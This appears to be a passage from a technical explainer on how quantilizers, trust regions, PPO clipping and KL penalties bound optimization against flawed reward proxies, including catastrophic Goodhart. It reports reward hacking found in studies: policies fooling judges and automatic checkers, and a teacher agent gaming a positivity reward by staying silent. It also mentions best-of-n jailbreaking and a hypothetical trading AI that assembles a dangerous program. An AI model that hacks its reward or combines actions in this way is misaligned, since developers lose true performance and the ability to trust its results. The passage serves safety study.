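Best-of-n scores slightly less because it doesn't use its full cap. When there are very many possible answers, the density ratio of an answer is n × F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of base answers that score below it. This form appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026). For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the very top but only about 3.9 at the 90th percentile, and about 35% of best-of-10 answers come from below that percentile. A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything above the 90th percentile exactly ten times as likely. As a result, best-of-10 beats a random draw from the base at most 10/11 (91%) of the time, while the 0.1-quantilizer would do so about 95% of the time.

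Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from its base as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to the *Rényi divergences*, a family that gives more weight to the largest density ratios as the parameter α grows. KL is the case α = 1. For n = 10, the bound rises to 1.66 nats at α = 2 and approaches ln 10, or 2.30 nats, as α increases. This limit is the logarithm of the cap on the density ratio.

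A true quantilizer for a language model takes little more work than best-of-n. The comments on *Explained Simply* include a recipe. A developer samples many answers from a model thought to be safe, estimates the score at the chosen percentile, and then draws fresh answers until one scores above that estimate. The last step takes about 1/q draws on average, so the compute needed grows quickly as q shrinks.

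In either form, the cap protects people only while n is much smaller than the average number of tries needed to produce the harm. Beirami and colleagues mention that others have used best-of-n to jailbreak models, getting answers they would normally refuse to give. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who draws 10,000 answers and keeps the most harmful one faces a cap of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is no limit on a probability. The cap also doesn't ensure that a larger n improves the answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, or fall from the start.

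### One decision or many

So far the agent has made a single choice, but most agents make many. Quantilizing each choice separately differs from quantilizing the whole plan. Taylor shows this with two games. In each, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its score. Under the base distribution, both numbers are uniformly random, and q is 1/8.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. These pairs fill a corner covering 1/64 of the square of possible pairs, so each is 64 times as likely as under the base. An agent that quantilizes the pair instead samples from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so each is only 8 times as likely as under the base. If all the hidden cost lies in the corner, the expected cost is 64 times the base's for the first agent and 8 times for the second.

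The first agent scores more on average, 1.875 against about 1.67. But an agent that quantilized pairs with q = 1/64 would average about 1.88 with the same cap of 64, so quantilizing separately isn't an efficient way to use a looser cap.

The ratios multiply across decisions, as they do across tokens under a grammar mask. With q = 0.1 at each step, three decisions allow a ratio of 1,000. A hundred decisions, each from the top 1%, allow 10^200, which is too large to be a useful limit. Such an agent can take steps that each look fairly human but together form a sequence no person would have produced.

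The 1/q bound still holds if a plan's cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision. Each decision's expected cost is then at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution, so the same bound applies to the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of this kind, treating the unknown cost as a penalty added to the reward at each step in an environment with finitely many states. The best policy then needs only the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

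Taylor warns that this assumption can be very wrong, and gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base does either with a probability of one half, so no policy can make any single trade more than twice as likely as the base does. If the total harm were the sum of the harm from each trade, the AI could do at most twice as much harm as the base. But suppose another computer writes each purchase to a file as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the file as a program after a million trades. An AI that chose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI would be certain to start it, while the base would produce that exact sequence with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000.

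Taylor adds that quantilizing decisions separately wouldn't produce this outcome and seems harmless in most cases. But the example rules out proving safety by examining one decision at a time, because almost all of the harm can come from the combination of decisions. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem, but it requires a trustworthy base distribution over whole plans, and the agent has to sample complete plans from it to find the best ones.

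## Trust regions and KL penalties: limiting distance from a policy

A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every option. Most reinforcement learning for language models instead limits how far one policy moves from another. A *trust region*, such as PPO's, limits each update relative to the current policy, so the reference changes during training. A *KL penalty* usually penalizes distance from a fixed reference policy.

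### Steps small enough to be safe

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a change to a policy is certain to improve it. Their method starts from each action's *advantage*, which is how much more reward the action brings than the current policy does on average from the same state. Switching at once to the actions with the highest estimated advantages can make the policy worse, because small errors in the estimates can affect every later step. If values run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, estimates that are off by 0.05 could let the policy's value drop by as much as 0.9.

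Their remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes a little of the new policy π′ into the old policy π:

π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′.

They prove that performance then rises by at least

α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here A is the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose, measured in the states that π visits, and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the possible loss in proportion to α², so if A is positive, a small enough step always helps. That step can be very small. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, their formula sets α to 0.0025, so the agent follows the new policy in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

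Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, extended the idea from mixtures to any change of policy. It measures the change by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound in this form:

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2ξγ/(1 − γ)² × D².

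The estimated gain is computed from the old policy's data, reweighted by the density ratio between the new policy and the old one. ξ is the largest advantage of any action, and D is the largest total variation distance in any state. Any policy that makes the right side positive is a real improvement. Both terms on the right are zero if the policy doesn't change, so an algorithm that keeps maximizing the right side never makes the policy worse.

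The subtracted term is large. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, it is about 2 units of reward when 1% of the probability moves and 198 when 10% moves. TRPO therefore maximizes the estimated gain under a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It averages this divergence over states instead of taking the maximum, and it approximates both the gain and the limit, so the proof no longer strictly applies. In practice, TRPO still tends to improve the policy steadily.

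Even the exact bound applies only to the reward the algorithm receives. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the theorem guarantees a steady rise in the proxy but not in the intended objective.

### What clipping limits

TRPO is complicated to run, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler device, *clipping*. For each sampled action, PPO maximizes

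min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where r is the action's density ratio relative to the policy that collected the data, A is now that action's estimated advantage, and ε is a setting, often 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't stop the policy from going further, because updates for other actions change the same network.

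On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on policy change, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The highest average with a KL penalty instead of clipping was 0.74. These penalties measured distance from the policy just before the update, so they were also trust regions, even though they are called penalties.

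Clipping measures distance crudely when there are many possible actions. The total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, and clipping checks |r − 1| for only one sampled action. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows, although 19% of the probability has moved. When Qi and colleagues lifted the limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a small model learned substantially faster.

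### How small steps add up

Suppose a policy outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution, and training can only shift the mean. A shift of d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2, so an update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by about 0.14 standard deviations. If 100 such updates all go the same way, the mean moves by 14.1 standard deviations and the policy ends 100 nats from where it started, even though the divergences of the individual updates add up to only 1 nat. If each update went left or right at random, the final divergence would average 1 nat, but a proxy with a consistent flaw pushes the mean in the same direction every time.

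Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in language models. When they trained without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Even a strict limit on each step allows this drift. If no update could change any of the five actions' probabilities by more than 20%, E's probability could still rise from 0.001 to 0.59 in 35 updates, which would raise the expected harm from 1 to about 590.

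### A penalty with a fixed reference

A KL penalty toward the starting model addresses the drift directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective for language models, which is to maximize

E[r] − λ KL(π ‖ p).

r is now the reward, and p is the reference, often the model after it has learned from example answers. Most papers write the penalty coefficient λ as β. Training programs usually add the reward at the end of an answer and apply the penalty at each token. Each token's penalty is about λ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. These penalties add up to λ times the logarithm of the whole answer's density ratio, so the total also penalizes unlikely combinations of tokens, which clipping each token doesn't do.

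A few lines of algebra prove the formula given earlier for the best policy under this penalty. Let Z = Σ p(a) e^(r(a)/λ), and define

π*(a) = p(a) e^(r(a)/λ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = λ ln(π*(a)/p(a)) + λ ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy doesn't affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy.

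For the five actions, the result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Probability of D | Probability of E | Expected harm | KL from the base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change from the base | 0.049 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.007 | 7 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.93 | 925 | 6.1 |

D, the best action, gains almost nothing at any of these settings. Optimizing under the penalty multiplies the odds of one action over another by e^(score difference/λ). Doubling the odds of D over C, which scores one point less, requires a λ of about 1.4, and at that setting the policy picks E almost every time. A strong penalty therefore suppresses small, correct differences in score before it suppresses one large error.

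Some methods combine the two devices by updating the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for shorter reasoning and adds a KL penalty so that the model doesn't abruptly learn to stop early. It periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so the penalty works like a trust region. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(score/λ), and k rounds have the same effect as one round with a coefficient of λ/k. With λ = 50, the probability of E after each of the first five rounds would be 0.007, 0.04, 0.22, 0.65 and 0.93.

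*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same formula to train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Since r(a) equals λ ln(π*(a)/p(a)) plus a constant, the log-ratio can replace the reward, and the constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO widens the gap in log-ratio between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is a frozen model, and the coefficient λ explicitly sets the balance between optimization and distance.

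A good fixed reference can also speed up learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a KL penalty toward a policy cloned from expert demonstrations and proves that the amount of experience sufficient to find a near-optimal policy is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The result assumes that the expert was close to optimal.

### Reward against distance from the start

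In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the rise and fall of true reward, as scored by their large reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves are:

- d × (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from the starting policy, and then confirmed it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

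Larger reward models and more training data for them led to higher true reward. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less than expected, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in either score. The two methods behaved similarly when compared by proxy score instead of divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak of true reward. A nat therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can diverge in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

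They also tested the KL penalty. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but the true reward at that distance did not change. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so they compared it to early stopping. They cautioned that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

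These experiments used GPT-3 models and simulated human preferences, so the constants don't directly apply to current systems. But if the penalty is no better than stopping training early, developers have less reason to use it.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Since 2025, many published recipes for training reasoning models have left out the KL penalty. One of them, *DAPO* (2025) from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. GRPO originally had both clipping and a KL penalty toward a frozen reference. DAPO drops the penalty on the grounds that training from human feedback aims to adjust behavior without moving far from the initial model, whereas learning to reason at length can change the model's distribution a lot.

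The need for a KL penalty also depends on the type of reward. DAPO avoids learned reward models because they are prone to reward hacking. It uses a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, and it rewrites the math problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes the check more reliable. A reward like this has fewer errors for the penalty to protect against.

DAPO keeps clipping but raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 could rise all the way to 1. The full recipe scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for plain GRPO. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, but its breakdown of the gain doesn't list that change separately, so it doesn't show whether the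 change helped.

*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, removes the KL penalty, following DAPO. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it, and adds a practical reason for omitting it, since the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. It also warns that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model does the scoring.

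### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Recent measurements give little reason to think that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge model that rates answers without reasoning first. A much larger model provided the trusted ratings. The policies showed similar reward hacking when trained without a penalty and with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

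The formula for the optimum suggests another limitation. Suppose a base model answers correctly 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer that fools an automatic checker 2% of the time, and fails the check the other 58%. The checker gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, so the penalized optimum multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and of wrong answers that pass by the same factor. Wrong answers remain 2 out of every 42 accepted answers, or about 5%, whatever the penalty coefficient.

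Training without a penalty can raise or lower that share. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), it lowered the share of tricks to about 10 percentage points below the base model's. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings unpenalized training did badly, and under one simple optimizer the share of tricks reached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. The penalty helps when the base model's mix of correct answers and tricks is better than the mix training would reach without it, and a developer may not know in advance whether that is true.

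Instead of a KL penalty, *Gradient Regularization* penalizes large gradients during training, which steers the policy toward flatter regions. The method is based on the idea that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change in the answer changes the score a lot. In one test, a small model learned grade-school math from a judge that could see the right answers. Without the gradient penalty, the model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed as the gradients grew. The penalty prevented this collapse. The method also beat a KL penalty in training on human preferences. Its theory covers only sharp peaks, so a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region could still mislead the policy.

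In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a penalty for moving away from a base policy prevented a disaster. For language models, the evidence so far supports the narrower view that the KL penalty mostly limits how much optimization takes place.

### Trust regions for long outputs

Without the penalty, clipping is the main remaining limit on distance in these recipes, and the theory behind it gets much weaker as answers get longer. One reason is that early tokens change the context for all later ones. Another is that the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical parameters, so the training data never come from exactly the policy being updated.

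*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical bound to an answer of T tokens. If the KL divergence is at most δ at every token, the bound allows the estimated gain to be wrong by up to T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, that is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

Their tighter bounds lower the figure to 35, or to 4.1 if the two policies' distributions over whole answers also differ by only 0.05 in total variation. They call the result non-vacuous, but 4.1 is still four times the full range of the reward, so it can't guarantee that an update with an estimated gain of a few hundredths is an improvement. The bound of 35 is proportional to δ, so lowering it to 0.05 would require a δ of about 0.00000014.

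Correcting for the mismatch by reweighting whole answers has the same problem, because density ratios multiply from token to token. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) shows that if the steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio of a sequence of T tokens is the one-step average raised to the power T. A one-step average of 1.001 becomes about 60 after 4,096 tokens, and 1.01 becomes about 5 × 10^17. At that point, a few answers with very large weights dominate any estimate.

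Li and colleagues propose *trust region masking*, which leaves an entire answer out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens is too high. It kept training stable for an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. The limit was 0.05 per token, 500 times the value in their calculation, so the experiment supports the method but not the guarantee. They also acknowledge that the guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, in which case no answers would be left out. They recommend using the share of accepted answers to test whether this assumption is plausible.

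The rule also discards long answers more often than short ones. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, training would discard about 5% of 500-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the limit by position, making it strictest at the start of an answer, where a change affects the most later tokens. It also adds a running budget for the divergence accumulated so far.

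Qi and colleagues studied how training breaks down by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. So did one whose trust region used probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those from the software that generated the answers.

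At most 0.5% of the updates made training unstable. Each of these updates lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 0.5, and blocking only them was enough to stabilize training. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage what it has already learned.

*Divergence proximal policy optimization* (DPPO) checks how much probability has moved rather than the probability ratio. It was more stable than GRPO on larger models and learned faster. It also raised scores from a learned reward model faster than GRPO and to a higher level. One of the resulting models did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of answer quality, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. But a trust region that makes training more efficient also lets a policy exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

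## What each kind of limit guarantees

Plausibility sets, quantilizers, trust regions and KL penalties all keep an optimizer near a base distribution, but they measure nearness in different ways. We can compare them by how high each lets the optimizer raise the probability of a harm that has probability δ under the base distribution.

Here x is the probability of harm under the new policy, where harm can be a single action or any set of outcomes, and w is an option's density ratio.

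- **Hard exclusion** by a probability threshold makes x equal to 0 if δ is below the threshold, because every harmful option is then excluded. If even one harmful option passes, x can be 1.
- **A ratio cap** of c gives x ≤ cδ, because each harmful option is at most c times as likely as before.
- **Chi-squared divergence** (χ²) is the average of (w − 1)² when options come from the base.
- **KL divergence** can also be written as the average of w ln w when options come from the base.
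- **Total variation distance**, the amount of probability that moves, is half the average of |w − 1| under the base.

For the last three, the bound follows from merging all the options into two outcomes, harm and no harm. The merged ratio x/δ is an average of the separate ratios. Since (w − 1)², w ln w and |w − 1| are all convex, averaging the ratios first can't increase the result. This is the *data-processing inequality*, which *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states for KL divergence. A budget for the whole distribution therefore covers the two-outcome version too:

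- Chi-squared budget B: (x − δ)² / (δ(1 − δ)) ≤ B
- KL budget K: x ln(x/δ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − δ)) ≤ K
- Total variation budget D: x − δ ≤ D

A policy can reach any of these limits exactly by making all the harmful options more likely by the same factor and everything else proportionally less likely, so no tighter bounds exist without more information about the options.

### The same policy as four budgets

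In the five-action example, the 0.1-quantilizer's largest density ratio is 10, its chi-squared divergence from the base is 5.67, its KL divergence is 1.75 nats and its total variation distance is 0.80. Suppose a designer sets a budget for each measure just large enough to allow this policy. The table shows the highest probability E could have under each budget, with a plausibility set for comparison.

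| Limit | Bound on x | Setting | Highest probability of E | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exclusion | 0, or no bound | one tenth of the top | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio cap | cδ | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chi-squared | δ + √(Bδ(1 − δ)) | 5.67 | 0.076 | 76 |
| KL | about (K + 0.69) / ln(1/δ) | 1.75 nats | 0.35 | 347 |
| Total variation | δ + D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 801 |

Only the ratio cap limits E's probability to 0.01, its value under the quantilizer. The other budgets also allow much worse policies than the quantilizer, and an optimizer would come close to the worst of them because E has by far the highest score. Limiting E's probability to 0.01 with a KL budget would require a budget of 0.014 nats, less than a hundredth of the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution.

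The measures differ in how heavily they penalize making a rare option common. Raising E's probability to 0.35 requires a density ratio of about 350. For each unit of probability that E receives, the chi-squared penalty is roughly that ratio, 350, while the KL penalty is at most its logarithm, 5.9. The total variation penalty is 1, however rare the option was. Laidlaw and colleagues give the same reason for preferring chi-squared to KL, since the KL penalty grows only slowly as behavior becomes less like the base's.

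The gap widens as harm gets rarer. With the same budgets, the highest possible probabilities are:

| Base probability of harm | Ratio cap | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.076 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0024 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.000075 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that, for a fixed budget, if harm has a very small probability δ in the base, the highest probability of harm after optimization is proportional to √δ under a chi-squared limit and to 1/ln(1/δ) under a KL limit. Making harm a million times rarer in the base thus lowers the KL bound only from 0.35 to 0.10.

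*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* gives ½ ln(1/(4δ)) as the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the probability of harm from δ under the base distribution to one half. The minimum is about 2.8 nats when δ is one in a thousand and 9.7 nats when it is one in a billion. Best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from its base, but its ratio cap keeps the probability of one-in-a-billion harm to at most 0.00006. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same 10 nats has no such cap, and the KL limit alone would allow it to do that harm half the time.

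### Which limits imply which

A strong limit implies the weaker ones. Under a ratio cap of c, the average density ratio under the new policy is at most c. That average equals 1 + χ², so χ² is at most c − 1. KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance.

None of these implications works in reverse, so a KL budget can't replace a chi-squared budget. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) includes a lemma that would limit the average density ratio to e^(2K) under a KL budget of K nats, but the five actions are a counterexample. At 1.75 nats, the lemma's limit is about 33, while the policy that gives E a probability of 0.35 has an average of about 121.

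A limit on total variation can allow actions that the base distribution would never take. Under a budget of 0.80, such an action can reach a probability of 0.80. A finite KL divergence, a finite chi-squared divergence, or a ratio cap keeps its probability at zero.

The other weakness of a total variation limit is that when an agent maximizes its expected proxy reward, only the actions with the highest proxy value become more likely. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this, and it holds even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted policy. Moving a unit of probability counts the same toward the limit wherever it goes, so the optimizer gets the most reward by moving it all to those actions. Among the five actions, with a limit of 0.80, the optimizer moves all the probability from A and B to E. C and D stay at 0.15 and 0.049, although D is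 the best action.

### How limits accumulate over many steps

A limit on each step guarantees less about the whole run as the run gets longer, because caps on the probability ratio multiply across steps. Top-p at 0.95 can make a single token at most 1.053 times as likely, so it can make a 1,000-token text up to about 2 × 10²² times as likely. Top-p alone doesn't optimize a score that could favor harmful text, but an optimizer with the same cap on each token could make a text certain even if it was extremely unlikely under the base distribution.

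Hard exclusion has the same problem. Under the one-tenth rule, a 20-token text that barely passes at every step could have a density 10²⁰ times lower than the text made of the top tokens at those steps. An optimizer may still choose it every time.

A run's total KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For chi-squared divergence, 1 + χ² multiplies across steps when the steps are independent, which produces the exponential growth that Chen and colleagues describe.

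This changes which limit gives the most useful bound. Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between two options that the base picks equally often, and its new policy picks the first option 55% of the time. Some runs of 100 choices are harmful, and the base produces one of these with probability 0.001.

| Measure | One choice | 100 choices | Bound on harm over 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1.1 | about 13,800 | none |
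| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 1.70 | 0.042 |
| KL, in nats | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Total variation, added up | 0.05 | 5 | none |

In the worst case, when the harmful runs are those with the most picks of the first option, their true probability is about 0.02. The ratio cap gave the tightest of the four bounds for a single decision, but it gives no bound here because it depends on the one run that the new policy favors most, in which all 100 choices go the same way. After 1,000 choices, chi-squared has grown to about 21,000, and its bound is useless too. The KL divergence is then 5.0 nats, which still limits the probability of harm to 0.80.

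Since KL adds up, a budget for a whole run is easy to state, but an optimizer can use much of it at any point in the run. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the entire conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to switch to saying nothing. Staying silent then added little KL, because a language model gives empty turns a high probability after a series of them. The student fell silent too, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5.

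Cohen and colleagues then made the conversation longer without raising the budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The teacher's empty turns stayed about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and became more frequent with a 20-nat budget, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Behavior can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is low, so the figure to watch is the total divergence.

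### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous score

How much of the score can come from error depends on how often the base distribution produces extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily close to zero. The policy in their proof raises the chance of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those scores is at least t, so this adds about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/δ), where δ is the base's chance of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail,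 ln(1/δ) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the base exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Its average score is 1.5. With c = 10, two choices of t give:

| t | Chance of exceeding t, base | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average score | KL, in nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
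| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

Both policies raise the average score elevenfold. The second policy's KL divergence from the base is very small, but it makes one kind of output ten trillion times as likely as the base does.

If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, nothing has improved. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true value is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the KL divergence is tiny, so the proxy goes to infinity while the average true value ends up no higher than under the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues also extend the proof to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. The KL-penalized optimum from the previous section doesn't exist here, because the average of e^(score/λ) under a heavy-tailed base is infinite for every λ.

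Limiting the quantity in the chi-squared column can prevent a runaway score. With a chi-squared budget of B, the average score can rise by at most σ√B, where σ is the score's standard deviation under the base. In the example, σ is 0.87, so a budget of 5.67 allows a rise of at most 2.1. But optimization can still fail to improve the true value. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only outputs above a score threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base's.

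Light tails change the result. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), adding 10 to the average in the same way would take a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and *independent* of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, as long as the true value is unbounded.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In one counterexample, the true value is normally distributed, and the error is zero except on mediocre outputs, whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average. For those outputs, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the outputs with the highest proxy scores are almost all mediocre ones with a large error.

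Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are light-tailed by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for inputs that Starling scores too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the base distribution and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. None of these results resemble the exploit in the theorem, which gains a large reward with little divergence, but the search covered a minute share of all possible texts, and reward models have changed a great deal since 2024.

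Gao and colleagues still saw true reward fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because errors and quality were not independent. If so, heavy tails can make a KL limit fail, but most failures measured in language models may have another cause. Capping the reward also removes the heavy tail, but this is a drawback when extreme outcomes are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss.

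### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Most penalties compare the probabilities of actions in each situation. In a long task, a slight change in those probabilities can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump with a proxy reward that puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base at each step takes almost the same actions, but over time it pushes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

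A limit on the occupancy measure catches this, because it also counts the states that each policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that per-action penalties can't give the same guarantee. Their theorem covers KL, chi-squared, total variation and similar measures, averaged over time and transformed by any increasing function. For each penalty, they construct a task with a correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

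In part of the construction, an agent nearly always starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of leaving it forever for a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time in each state. If the chance of leaving doubles to 2%, the KL divergence at each step in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the share of discounted time spent there drops from a half to a third. With a longer horizon and proportionally smaller chances of leaving, the divergence per step can be arbitrarily small, with about the same loss of time in the good state.

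The weakness comes from averaging over steps. In the same example, the *total* discounted divergence is about 0.13 nats for any horizon. Limiting that total also limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures, by the data-processing inequality, because the agent's state results from its earlier actions.

For a language model that writes text, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the summed per-token KL divergence equals the divergence between occupancy measures, because each partial text results from exactly one sequence of tokens. They expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the same actions can lead to different states.

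### Correlated proxies

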